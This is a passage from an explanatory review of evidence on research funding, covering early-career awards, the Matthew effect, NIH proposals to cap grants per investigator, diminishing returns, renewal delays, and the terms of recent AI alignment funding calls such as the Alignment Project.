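*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied everyone who applied between 2006 and 2016 for any of three early-career awards from the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's largest public funder of medical research. Applicants had a doctorate but had not yet led a grant, and their average age was 37. Of 2,030 applicants, 859 reached the final board, which funded 408. About half of the winners received an ordinary research grant, and the rest received fellowships that also provided training.

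The review scores were incomplete, so Stavropoulou and Viney could not compare people on either side of a funding line and used weighting instead. They estimated each finalist's chance of winning, P, from age, sex, institution, past publications, earlier funding and a few other characteristics. In the average, they gave each winner a weight of 1 and each loser a weight of P/(1 − P).

Suppose that 100 finalists have strong records and an 80% chance of winning, while another 100 have weaker records and a 20% chance. Then 80 strong finalists and 20 weaker ones will win, and 20 strong and 80 weaker ones will lose. Each strong loser gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each weaker one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After weighting, the losers also count as 80 strong and 20 weaker, so any remaining difference in output estimates the award's effect on people like the winners.

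Like matching, weighting can balance only recorded characteristics, so the estimated gain could be too large. Even so, Stavropoulou and Viney estimated an effect on papers per year of almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 standard deviations on either side, and an effect on citations that was also close to zero. In publication data the standard deviation is often about as large as the average, so the interval probably allows for a gain or loss of up to roughly 14%. A gain as large as the one for NIH fellows therefore looks unlikely, but a gain of 6%, as for R01 holders, is quite possible.

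These results cover 814 finalists. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded another 45 who were rejected but had won an early-career award from another funder, such as the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The comparison therefore shows what an award adds for someone who would otherwise have none. The MRC might prefer to know what its own award adds when other funders are also making offers, and that comparison should include the 45.

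As in the Japanese and Chilean studies, leaving out such people probably makes the award look more effective, but not by much. If the 45 published four papers a year and the other 406 losers published three, the average for all losers would be 3.1, so dropping the 45 would add only 0.1 papers a year to the apparent gain. The study found no gain even with this bias in the award's favour, which makes the result more convincing.

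The exclusion matters more for later research income. Winners' total research income was about 0.6 standard deviations higher than that of comparable losers, and their income as principal investigators was 1.2 standard deviations higher. The 45 missing losers were excluded because they found funding, so part of this gap comes from the choice of sample. It is also unclear from the main text whether later income includes the MRC award itself. If it does, winners would have higher income even if they never won anything else.

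Stavropoulou and Viney then analysed the 264 women and 395 men separately. Funded women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than unfunded women on three citation measures, two of which adjust for field, but did not publish significantly more papers. Funded men scored slightly lower than unfunded men, but the differences could be due to chance. A significant result in only one group does not establish that the effects differ, and comparing them directly gives only suggestive evidence that they do, with p-values of about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.05 for the three measures.

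Women may have gained more because the awards gave them protected time. Of 24 female award holders whom Stavropoulou and Viney interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award, and women praised its maternity policies and mentoring. Everyone interviewed had won an award, so the interviews can't show how unfunded women managed.

### Grants for a period abroad

Two studies of mobility grants, which pay young researchers to work in another country, had the scores or rankings that the MRC study lacked. *Getting off to a flying start* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) studied the Dutch Rubicon grant, which pays for up to two years abroad. Researchers must apply within a year of finishing the doctorate and can apply only once, so nobody in the comparison group could win it later.

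Among 873 applicants within four ranks of the funding line, a grant added about one paper over five years to a base of about nine. The standard error was also about one paper, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of one paper to a gain of three. Non and colleagues correctly describe this as no significant effect, but the central estimate is close to the 0.86 papers that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH fellows. There was no sign of more citations per paper or more new co-authors.

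The study may slightly understate the gain because it leaves out 59 winners who turned the grant down. Some of them probably had better offers, while unsuccessful applicants with equally good offers stay in the comparison.

*Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) studied a Swiss grant that pays for up to three years abroad and requires at least a year of postdoctoral experience. It traced where 1,132 applicants went, which gives an unusually direct measure of how much of the funded activity was additional. Near the funding cutoff, winning raised the chance of being abroad in the first year by 47 percentage points. Nearly all winners went abroad, so about half would apparently have gone without the grant. The effect fell to 24 points after five years and disappeared by the seventh.

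Baruffaldi and colleagues found that winning had no significant effect on the number of papers or on the chance of being a professor after five years. But winners did publish in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. The increase was 1.37, compared with an average of 2.93 among applicants before they applied. The share of winners' co-authors who were new rose by 20 percentage points.

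Winners also cited their own earlier work less, which suggests that they took up new topics. But they entered no more new fields than losers did (1.5 on average, against 1.6), so the grant seems to have redirected them within their specialities.

The gains went almost entirely to people receiving their first mobility grant. Among the 38% who had already held one, the effects on journals and co-authors were negligible. This could reflect diminishing returns among people at nearly the same career stage. Baruffaldi and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the benefit comes from moving, and a second grant often just extends a stay abroad. The comparison is imperfect because the Swiss funder seems to have favoured applicants without an earlier grant.

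### Starting and Advanced Grants from the ERC

Ghirelli and colleagues also reported separate results for younger and senior ERC applicants. Their wider analysis uses difference-in-differences to compare all winners with the better-ranked half of the unsuccessful applicants.

| | Starting Grants (younger) | Advanced Grants (senior) |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 2,117 | 1,566 |
| Unsuccessful applicants | 1,404 | 1,690 |
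| Output at the funding line | No overall effect, but gains in physics | No effect |
| Output in the wider comparison, after nine years | More papers in the top 1% of journals, higher h-index | More papers, including in the top 10% of journals |

A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. The wider comparison suggests that younger winners gained more in prestige and senior winners more in volume, but it doesn't show which group gained more overall. The effects are measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is a different number of papers in each group.

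The study found no effect of Advanced Grants at the funding line, but it could easily have missed one. Before they applied, narrow winners had published about 20 fewer papers than narrow losers, with a standard error of 15. Because the study counts every paper since the start of a career, a gain of five papers from the grant would have been almost impossible to detect. The same check for Starting Grants gave a difference of 0.8 papers, with a standard error of 2.3. The test for younger researchers was therefore more precise, though it could still have missed a gain of one or two papers.

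Ghirelli and colleagues also excluded 720 unsuccessful applications by people who later won an ERC grant. This should have made the grants look more effective, but they still found no general gain at the funding cutoff. Top-ranked winners showed gains for both types of grant, so an applicant's rank seems to matter more than seniority in these data.

### Winning the next grant

An early award may help its winner's career even if it does not raise output. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognized scientists tend to receive more recognition, a pattern he called the Matthew effect. Early grants are a good place to look for this effect because reviewers often see an applicant's previous awards.

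*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhDs in the Netherlands. The funder followed its rankings strictly, so the paper could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the funder's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
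| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Part of the gap in mid-career grants arose because fewer losers than winners applied. Bol and colleagues found that this difference was not due to losers leaving academia or moving abroad. Losers may have been discouraged, or may have lacked the resources to prepare a strong proposal.

Losers who applied for a mid-career grant also won one less often, at 25% (10/40) compared with about 44% of winners (26/59). The difference in application rates accounts for roughly five to eight of the 16 percentage points, depending on which group's success rate we use, and the difference in success rates accounts for the rest. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write a better proposal.

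Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni grant collected about €180,000 more from four large Dutch and European schemes than those who narrowly missed one, not counting the Veni itself. Including the Veni, the difference was about €430,000. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in papers, citations or h-index at the funding line. Either the losers found enough money elsewhere or the extra money added little to measured output. Both possibilities count against a large gain from an early-career award for applicants near the line.

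The extra €180,000 also doesn't increase total research funding. Later schemes have limited budgets, so if an early award helps its winner get a later grant, somebody else probably misses out.

The Matthew effect looks much smaller in a replication by the Research on Research Institute, which covered 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants for early-career grants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers later won another grant from the same funder. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the funding lines, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore reflected differences between the applicants. There is about a 9% probability that the true effect near the line is zero or negative.

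Funders differ widely around this average. Near the funding cutoff in Luxembourg, 46% of winners and 14% of losers won a later grant. At Canada's national health research funder, a larger share of losers (50%) than winners (38%) won one. The Canadian funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may have kept them in the competition. The Dutch result could also be real but atypical, because young researchers in the Netherlands depend heavily on a single funder's series of grants.

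The institute also built a statistical model of all the applications, inferring each applicant's quality from review scores and citations. For an applicant of average quality, winning raised the chance of applying again within five years from 29% to 36%. Winning did not raise later review scores, and may have lowered them slightly. This suggests that the Matthew effect arises mainly because winners reapply more often, not because reviewers favour them. The institute did not track applicants across funders, so some losers who appear to have given up may have applied elsewhere, in which case the effect of losing on their careers is smaller still.

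### Do narrow losers end up doing better?

The same facts about reapplication are relevant to a finding that seems to contradict the Matthew effect. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that junior NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding but stayed in research published about as many papers as narrow winners, and their papers received more citations. Besides selection, the study suggests that failure can teach useful lessons or make people work harder, while success can make them complacent.

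The Research on Research Institute found the same pattern among applicants near the line who applied again five years later. Before the second application, the losers' papers had an average citation score of 6.35, compared with 3.90 for the winners', where 1 is the average for the field and year. But among everyone near the line, including those who never applied again, winners and losers had similar scores after the first decision. If rejection had improved people's research, the losers should have been ahead in that comparison too.

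An invented example shows how reapplication could produce this result. Suppose the grant has no effect on citations. Half of the winners and half of the losers have a citation score of 1, and the rest have a score of 3. Winners are equally likely to apply again whatever their score, while losers apply again mostly if their score is 3.

| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 1 | 50 | 50 |
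| People with a score of 3 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average for everyone** | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| Score of 1 and applied again | 20 | 5 |
| Score of 3 and applied again | 20 | 25 |
| **Average for those who applied again** | **2.0** | **2.7** |

Anyone who looked only at the people who applied again would conclude that rejection had raised citations by a third.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* tried to correct for dropout by removing the least-cited winners until the same share of each group remained. In the example, this means removing ten winners with a score of 1, which raises the winners' average to 2.3. The losers still appear to be ahead because the groups, though now equal in size, still differ in how strongly they were selected.

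The institute did not have the NIH data, so it cannot show that selection explains the original result. Much of the pattern in its own data came from one Austrian funder, and the pattern did not appear for any funder when applications were ten years apart. Selection is still the more likely explanation, so the setback finding is a poor reason to withhold grants from junior researchers. However, the institute's comparison of everyone near the funding line also gives no sign that winning raised citations.

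### Keeping people in research

Most of these studies follow researchers for five to ten years, but a grant that keeps someone in research could increase research output for decades. Suppose five in every hundred grants keep someone who would otherwise have left, and each of these people publishes two papers a year. Together they publish 50 papers in five years, or half a paper per grant, and 300 papers in 30 years, or three per grant.

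A five-year study that counts people who leave as publishing nothing would include the half paper but could easily fail to detect it. The standard error in the Rubicon study was twice that size. A study that drops people who leave would miss the benefit. So finding no gain in papers does not rule out a worthwhile effect on retention.

Direct evidence that early awards have this effect is weak. In the Rubicon data, 14% of unsuccessful applicants near the funding line had stopped publishing within five years, compared with 6% of winners. Much of that gap may reflect differences between the applicants. After adjusting for earlier output and other characteristics, winning at the line reduced the chance of stopping by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2. When Non and colleagues included applicants further from the line, the estimated reduction was 6.5 points and statistically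 significant before those adjustments, but borderline after them. They found no effect on whether people were still publishing after 2017.

The Swiss mobility grant had no effect on whether applicants left academia, but 94% of them stayed, so there was little room for it to improve retention. The MRC study had no data on promotions or permanent posts. In the NIH study, applicants who narrowly missed funding were more likely to disappear from the NIH's records, but someone who stops applying to the NIH may still be doing research with other funding or for a company.

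The samples in these studies may also consist of the wrong people. As Non and colleagues point out, reviewers had judged everyone in their sample good enough to fund, so the unsuccessful applicants probably found other academic jobs. An award is more likely to keep someone in research if their contract is about to end and they have no other offer. Such people may not be near the funding cutoff, and years since the doctorate are only a rough guide to who they are.

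Whether retention benefits a field depends on how many posts it has. Researchers who narrowly won a Veni grant were nine percentage points more likely to become full professors than those who narrowly missed one, but Dutch universities probably appointed about as many professors as they would have anyway. If so, the field gained only the difference between the person who got the post and the person who would otherwise have had it. Keeping a trained researcher adds more where suitable people are scarcer than posts, or where the grant pays for a post that would not otherwise exist.

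## Laboratories that already hold several grants

The estimate that an R01 adds 6% or 7% to a researcher's papers pools applicants with no other funding and applicants with a lot of it. A funder considering a proposal from a professor who already has three grants needs to know what a fourth would add. Many NIH grants go to such people. The NIH (2017) reported that 10% of its investigators received over 40% of its funding, and that late-career investigators were the only group whose share was growing.

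### The Grant Support Index

In May 2017 Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, proposed a limit on how much support one investigator could hold. Each grant would earn points on a Grant Support Index according to its type, complexity and size. The limit would be 21 points, equal to three single-investigator R01s. Anyone over the limit who applied for another grant would have to explain how they would cut back if they won it. Collins preferred points to dollars because research costs more in some fields than in others. He expected the limit to affect about 6% of investigators and to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards.

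Collins argued that investigators with more projects, staff and applications to manage have less time for research, so each further grant adds less. He also argued that nobody can predict where discoveries will come from, so more people working on different problems should make more discoveries. The biologist Bruce Alberts had called for a limit on similar grounds in 1985.

The main evidence was an analysis by Michael Lauer, the NIH official in charge of outside research, and his colleagues. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) describes the analysis. Lauer's team added up each investigator's points and measured output by how often other scientists cited the investigator's papers, relative to papers in the same field. They then plotted the logarithm of output against the logarithm of points. Output rose with points, but the curve flattened,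 which the NIH interpreted as diminishing returns.

Scientists objected to the method and the likely side effects. FABBS's *NIH Scraps Grant Support Index, Announces Next Generation Researchers Initiative* (2017) reports concerns that a cap would discourage team science, complex trials and research networks, and weaken support for infrastructure and training. The American Thoracic Society also worried about peer review and training grants (*NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap*, 2017). If a training grant counts towards the limit, a senior scientist has a reason to stop running one, even though most of the money goes to students.

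The NIH dropped the index in June, about a month after announcing it. It replaced the index with the Next Generation Researchers Initiative, which set aside money for early-stage and mid-career investigators. According to FABBS, the funding began at $210 million, with a goal of $1.1 billion a year after five years. The new policy still moved money towards less established researchers, but it didn't limit how many grants anyone could hold.

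### Diminishing returns in numbers

Suppose a laboratory's output grows with the square root of its funding, as in the simple model earlier, and all grants are the same size. These figures are invented.

| Grants held | Papers in five years | Added by the last grant | Papers per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
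| 5 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

Each additional grant here still raises output, but by less than the one before. If a funder moved a laboratory's fifth grant to an equally able researcher with no funding, the laboratory would lose 2.4 papers and the researcher would gain 10.

That comparison overstates the newcomer's gain, because the newcomer probably has some university money already. If that money is worth as much as one grant, the newcomer gains only 4.1 papers. A newcomer less than 57% as productive as the professor at the same level of funding would then gain less than the professor lost. The curve alone is therefore not enough to justify spreading money. A funder also needs to know how able the alternative recipients are and what other funding they have.

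The flattening of Lauer's curve is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it appears, because both axes were logarithmic. On such a plot, the slope is an elasticity, and returns diminish only if it is below 1. Suppose laboratories with one, two, four and eight grants produce 10, 28, 70 and 147 papers. The plotted curve flattens, because each doubling of grants multiplies output by less than the one before. Yet papers per grant rise from 10 to more than 18, so the largest laboratory is the most efficient. Mairesse and colleagues point out that one can't infer from the shape of Lauer's curve that smaller laboratories are more efficient.

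### Berg's plateau

Lauer's analysis followed a 2010 analysis at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that funds much of its basic research. Jeremy Berg, then the institute's director, looked at 2,938 investigators who held at least one of its main research grants in 2006 and counted the papers linked to their NIH grants from 2007 to mid-2010. The median investigator had $220,000 a year in direct costs and six papers. The number of papers and the average impact factor of the journals rose with funding only up to about $700,000 a year.

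That peak is at more than three times the median investigator's funding, so it is weak evidence against a second grant. Berg also compared investigators by number of grants. Mairesse and colleagues report his medians as 11.5 papers for investigators with one NIH grant and 23.5 for those with two, with a much smaller increase from the third grant onwards. He must have counted papers differently here, since the median in the first analysis was six. But if the pattern is right, a second grant is associated with as many extra papers as the first.

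Funding was a poor predictor of any one person's output. In a follow-up blog post collected in NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity*, Berg reported a correlation of 0.14 between funding and papers, so a linear fit explains only about 2% of the variation in papers.

Where the plateau falls also depends on the method. In 2016, Berg's successor, Jon Lorsch, and his colleagues repeated the analysis with investigators from 2010, counting a wider range of NIH money. According to Mairesse and colleagues' summary, papers stopped increasing at about $300,000. In Canada, *Big Science vs. Little Science* found no plateau, although the grants there were far below Berg's $700,000. It would be hard to justify basing a funding limit on one of these thresholds rather than another.

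### Why these curves don't give the effect of money

Berg, Lauer and Lorsch all compared people who had more money with people who had less, and these people differ in other ways.

Better researchers attract more money, so the next dollar probably adds less than the curve suggests. The critics' objection therefore weakens the case for giving large laboratories another grant.

Differences in cost can have the opposite effect, making returns appear to diminish when they don't. Suppose that a fruit-fly laboratory publishes 10 papers on $200,000, a mouse laboratory publishes 12 on $800,000, and each would double its output with twice the money. Neither has diminishing returns, but plotting both on one graph would suggest that an extra $600,000 buys only two papers. The Canadian study has a similar problem. It found that researchers with a second grant, from the country's health research funder,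 published no more papers than those without one, but health research may cost more per paper.

Laboratories also produce papers with funding that is not in the data. Berg had no figures for funding from outside the NIH, and he warned readers to treat his results with some scepticism. He related papers from 2007 onwards to funding in 2006, though some of that work must have depended on grants from earlier or later years.

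Mairesse and colleagues tried to address these problems using data on 240 investigators and 1,544 public grants from 2000 to 2010 at one small, highly selective American university. They credited a paper to a grant if the principal investigator wrote the paper with a doctoral student or postdoc paid from that grant. They then compared each investigator's output in years with more and less money, which removes lasting differences in ability and most differences in field. Because a good run of papers can bring in money, they also used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in funding that should be unrelated to such runs.

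The elasticity of the number of papers with respect to funding was 0.33, and that of the average journal impact factor was −0.11. Doubling an investigator's funding would therefore raise the number of papers by 26% and lower their average impact factor by 7%, so output weighted by impact factor would rise by about 16%. Extra money still produced more papers even for the best-funded investigators in the sample.

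An elasticity of 0.33 means the next dollar adds a third as much as the average dollar. For example, an investigator who publishes 30 papers on $1 million averages three per $100,000. Another $100,000 is 10% more money, so it adds about 3.3% more papers, or one paper. A newcomer who would add more than one similar paper for the same sum is the better choice. Mairesse and colleagues cite a higher elasticity, 0.6, from a study of an Italian biotechnology programme.

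They also found that grants compete with each other inside a laboratory. A 10% larger grant produced about 4% more papers, but it produced about 2% fewer when the investigator's other grants were 10% larger. This fits Collins's argument about time. With total funding held constant, more grants meant more papers in less prominent journals. A funder that cares about quality might therefore do better to give an investigator one large grant than two small ones.

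This is better evidence than the NIH's own, but it comes from a preliminary paper on an elite group. Mairesse and colleagues expect the trade-off between quantity and quality to be worse at ordinary universities. They also don't count papers that students and postdocs published without the principal investigator.

### The case for concentration

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large sums to a few researchers or smaller sums to many. Most favoured spreading the money. Only 24 measured how performance varied with the amount of funding, and 28 were opinion pieces, editorials or blog posts, many from the NIH and other funders. Most of the 24 found that returns flattened or diminished above some threshold, which differed between fields and countries. Their agreement is weaker evidence than their number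 suggests if these studies share the weaknesses of Berg's analysis.

Supporters of concentration point out that some projects need enough people with different skills, and instruments that no small grant would cover. One large grant can produce a result where ten grants, each too small to buy the instrument, would produce nothing. Large, stable funding also lets a group take on risky work, keep experienced staff and attract good recruits, and it leaves reviewers with fewer proposals to read. Supporters' main argument is that a few scientists do most of the work that matters, so a funder that wants important results should back them.

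Aagaard and colleagues single out Hicks and Katz as the clearest supporters of this view. Hicks and Katz argue that funders dislike inequality and so spread money more evenly than researchers' output would justify. This argument can hold even if returns diminish. In the square-root model, a funder gets the most papers when funding is exactly as unequal as output. If output is more unequal than funding, as Hicks and Katz say, money should move towards the most productive people.

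Berg's data seem to show the opposite, since the number of papers levels off as funding rises. Both findings can be true if the researchers who publish the most aren't the ones with the most money, and a correlation of 0.14 is weak enough to allow that. In that case, a funder would gain by moving money to people who produce a lot with their current funding, some of whom already hold several grants.

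*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, a study of life science and medicine, reports that researchers with larger grants produced more work on topics that later grew rapidly, but the smallest grants produced the most per yen. Schemes that gave small sums to varied researchers without outstanding records also did better per yen. Researchers may therefore prefer a larger grant while funders prefer to give more small ones. However, the study left out co-investigators and the staff whom large grants pay, so it probably understates what those grants achieved.

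### Reallocating money by researchers' own beliefs

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey instead of counting papers, because papers are a poor measure of knowledge. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

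The reasoning is that professors will give up more salary for a grant they can use well. Suppose two professors care equally about discoveries, but one would give up $20,000 in salary for a $100,000 grant and the other only $5,000. The first presumably expects to produce four times as much with it. The full model also allows for differences in how much people value salary, leisure and research, and treats time as a second input. Doubling a professor's research money therefore doesn't double output, because their hours can't double too.

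Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile of estimated productivity was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, the ratio was 29. More productive professors already had more money and time on average, but resources were far from perfectly matched to productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that the best allocation of the same resources would raise total output by about 160%.

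The professors who would gain are those whose resources fall furthest short of their estimated productivity. Being young or having a small budget isn't enough to put someone in this group, and because productivity differs so much between professors, an efficient allocation could still be very unequal. The estimates also can't separate a professor's own ability from advantages built up over a career, such as a trained team. A newcomer might achieve little with a grant today but a great deal with one after five years of support.

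Bertolotti and colleagues call their results plausible upper bounds. The trades were hypothetical, and some professors may be overconfident. In the model, a 40% larger budget, divided as it is now, would increase output as much as the reallocation. It is hard to believe that 40% more money would more than double what American professors discover, so the 160% figure deserves little confidence. A funder also couldn't easily copy the method, because applicants who knew their answers determined their funding would have a strong reason to exaggerate.

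### The NIH tries again

The NIH returned to the idea of a limit in June 2026, when its *Request for Information* (2026) proposed capping each investigator at two, three or four research project grants, a category that includes R01s. A shared grant would count in full toward the cap of every principal investigator on it.

| Cap | Investigators above it | Money freed per year | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
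| 4 grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion (4.8%) | 1,900 |
| 3 grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion (7.7%) | 3,020 |
| 2 grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion (13.3%) | 5,230 |

The top row is odd because, if 1.2% of investigators would give up 4.8% of the money, each would give up about four times the average investigator's total funding. Their surplus grants must be very numerous or very large. Some may fund clinical trials, and even Lorsch, who argued for smaller laboratories, accepted that trials can require large teams.

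NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that, of nearly 3,300 responses, 40% opposed the cap, 27% supported it and 32% were mixed. Respondents chose whether to reply, so these shares don't measure what scientists in general think. About 750 asked for a cap on dollars instead. A limit on the number of grants restricts an investigator with three small grants but not one with two very large ones, and it encourages everyone to ask for fewer, larger grants. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, supported a cap of three grants if the NIH phased it in and gave less weight to shared grants. In August the NIH had still not made a decision.

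Meanwhile the NIH has been moving money towards newcomers in other ways. In the 2026 fiscal year, 1,648 early-stage investigators received an R01 or its equivalent, a record and 25% more than the ten-year average, according to the NIH (2026). But the agency made nearly 12% fewer awards overall than in the year before President Trump returned to office, according to an Association of American Medical Colleges analysis cited in The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), so other researchers must have received fewer. Laboratories with four grants may have lost one, or mid-career researchers may have lost their only one, and these losses would have very different effects on output.

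One reason for the fall is that the NIH now pays for more grants up front. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) examines this change. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year used to take $500,000 from the first year's budget. Paid up front, it takes $2.5 million, which leaves less for new projects that year.

The NIH also limits each investigator to six applications a year, as Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains. This does little to prevent anyone from accumulating grants. An investigator who submits six applications a year and wins one in five would hold about five or six grants at a time, if each lasts four or five years.

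### A second grant as insurance

An additional grant also keeps a laboratory running when another grant is late, a benefit that paper counts don't measure. R01s usually last four or five years, and investigators must then apply to renew them. Even a successful renewal can arrive after the old money has run out, for example because Congress has not passed a budget.

*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) uses payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose renewals were more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewals came on time. Among investigators with a single R01, the late group spent 26% less in the average month over the two years around the expiry date. Their spending began to fall before the grant expired, presumably because they expected trouble with the renewal. At its lowest, it was 94% below the on-time group's, and it took about nine months after expiry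 to catch up. Investigators with several R01s kept their total spending stable.

Delays are not random, and the NIH may speed up funding for the projects it likes best. This is unlikely to explain why spending collapsed and then recovered, since a weaker project would not suddenly need less money for a few months. The records omit money from the university, so the laboratories may have kept more of their work going than the figures suggest. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether delays reduced the number of papers.

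*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, the follow-up by Tham and three co-authors, linked such records to tax data to track the people in these laboratories. More than 20% of successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 were over 30 days late, according to Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*. In laboratories with one R01, a delay made staff 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American employment records, an increase of almost 40%. For students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points, or about 60%. The earnings of people from these laboratories fell by 20% relative to the others. In laboratories with more than one R01, a delay had no effect on any employment outcome.

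People who take jobs abroad also disappear from American records, so not all of these people were out of work. But the effect was concentrated among people born in the United States, so most were probably not foreign postdocs going home. The fall in earnings also makes it less likely that they left for better jobs in industry.

These results complicate the case for spreading grants as thinly as possible. If every laboratory had exactly one R01, every late renewal would threaten somebody's job. A second grant protects against this, but there is no sign that a fourth adds much protection. As an alternative to a second grant, the Good Science Project suggests that the NIH could pay investigators with one R01 for up to six months after the grant expires and deduct the money from the renewal. That would cost far less than another R01, although the NIH would lose the money whenever a renewal failed.

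The issue has become more pressing. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) finds that the NIH took longer to issue awards in 2025 and 2026, and that many universities did not learn which grants it would fund until late in the fiscal year.

### Who wins a grant and who is paid from it

The students and postdocs in Tham's laboratories had won no grants themselves and worked on grants held by someone more senior. A comparison of "established" and "early-career" winners therefore counts all of that money as "established".

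Sattari and colleagues studied NIH funding and found the largest effects on papers that the principal investigator did not co-author. People's pay took up 68% of the funding, according to *Federal research funding has positive 'ripple effects'* (2022), Ohio State University's summary of the study. At that share, a grant worth $500,000 a year would provide $340,000 to pay faculty, postdocs, students and other staff. When funding rose, faculty gained the most papers in absolute terms, but students and postdocs gained more in percentage terms. The same division appeared among R01 and fellowship applicants, but here a single grant to a senior researcher can produce both kinds of gain.

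Sattari and colleagues also found that research quality did not decline as teams grew, whereas Mairesse and colleagues found that average journal quality fell as funding rose. But only Sattari and colleagues counted papers that staff and students wrote without the principal investigator, so at least part of the apparent decline in large laboratories may come from leaving those papers out.

A grant to a professor that pays for a postdoc differs from a grant to the postdoc herself. A postdoc on a professor's grant usually works on the professor's project, can't take the money to another university, and gains no record of winning grants to show future funders. She might also have found a similar job in another laboratory without the grant. In that case, the grant would have moved her from one team to another without increasing the number of people doing research.

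A cap on grants could also change who holds a grant on paper but little else. Under the NIH's 2026 proposal, a university could keep a grant that takes a professor over the limit by asking to transfer it to a colleague. The NIH gives the example of an assistant professor in another department who does similar research. The assistant professor might gain real control of the project and its budget, but respondents to the proposal warned that the original professor might give up the title and keep running the work.

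## Who could apply to alignment calls, and who won

Since 2023, funders have run at least seven large alignment calls open to academics. The earliest, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, covered keeping AI systems safe under extreme conditions and monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. NSF ran it with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later held its own call for technical AI safety research. OpenAI offered Superalignment Fast Grants for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

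Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has run several calls. In 2026 it also joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and two other funders in a call on the safety of interacting AI agents. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, leads a fund called the Alignment Project.

| Call | Deadline | Total | Size of award |
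|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | May 2023 and January 2024 | $10.9 million for the first 11 projects | About $1 million on average |
| OpenAI | February 2024 | $10 million | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | Awards announced February 2025 | $10 million | About $370,000 on average |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2025 | About $40 million planned | No fixed size |
| Alignment Project | September 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
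| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | May 2026 | Not stated | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above |
| Joint call on AI agents | August 2026 | Not stated | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million |

The NSF figures come from ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. NSF has since archived the programme.

OpenAI's grants were open to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and applicants did not need previous alignment work. OpenAI also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. This was the only award in these calls clearly reserved for students or early-career researchers. Coefficient Giving listed 21 research areas and was willing to pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation.

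### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and gave applicants six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. By the February 2026 awards, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant was about £450,000.

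The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months. Grants can pay for the salaries of staff, postdocs and PhD students on the project, as well as software, minor equipment, computing and travel. They can't pay for training or for equipment meant to outlast the project, and the institute does not intend them to cover a whole four-year PhD. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, winners could also draw on up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon. Canada set aside up to $1 million of the fund for Canadian research, but the call did not reserve any money for early-career researchers.

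Several of the terms favour people with permanent posts. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant, which rules out most PhD students and could rule out a postdoc with one year left on her contract who wants to lead a two-year project. The rule may therefore exclude some of the people an award would be most likely to keep in research. AISI also ends the agreement if the winner moves to another university, and junior researchers move more often than professors. However, AISI did let independent researchers apply, and offered to pair them with an organisation that could manage the grant.

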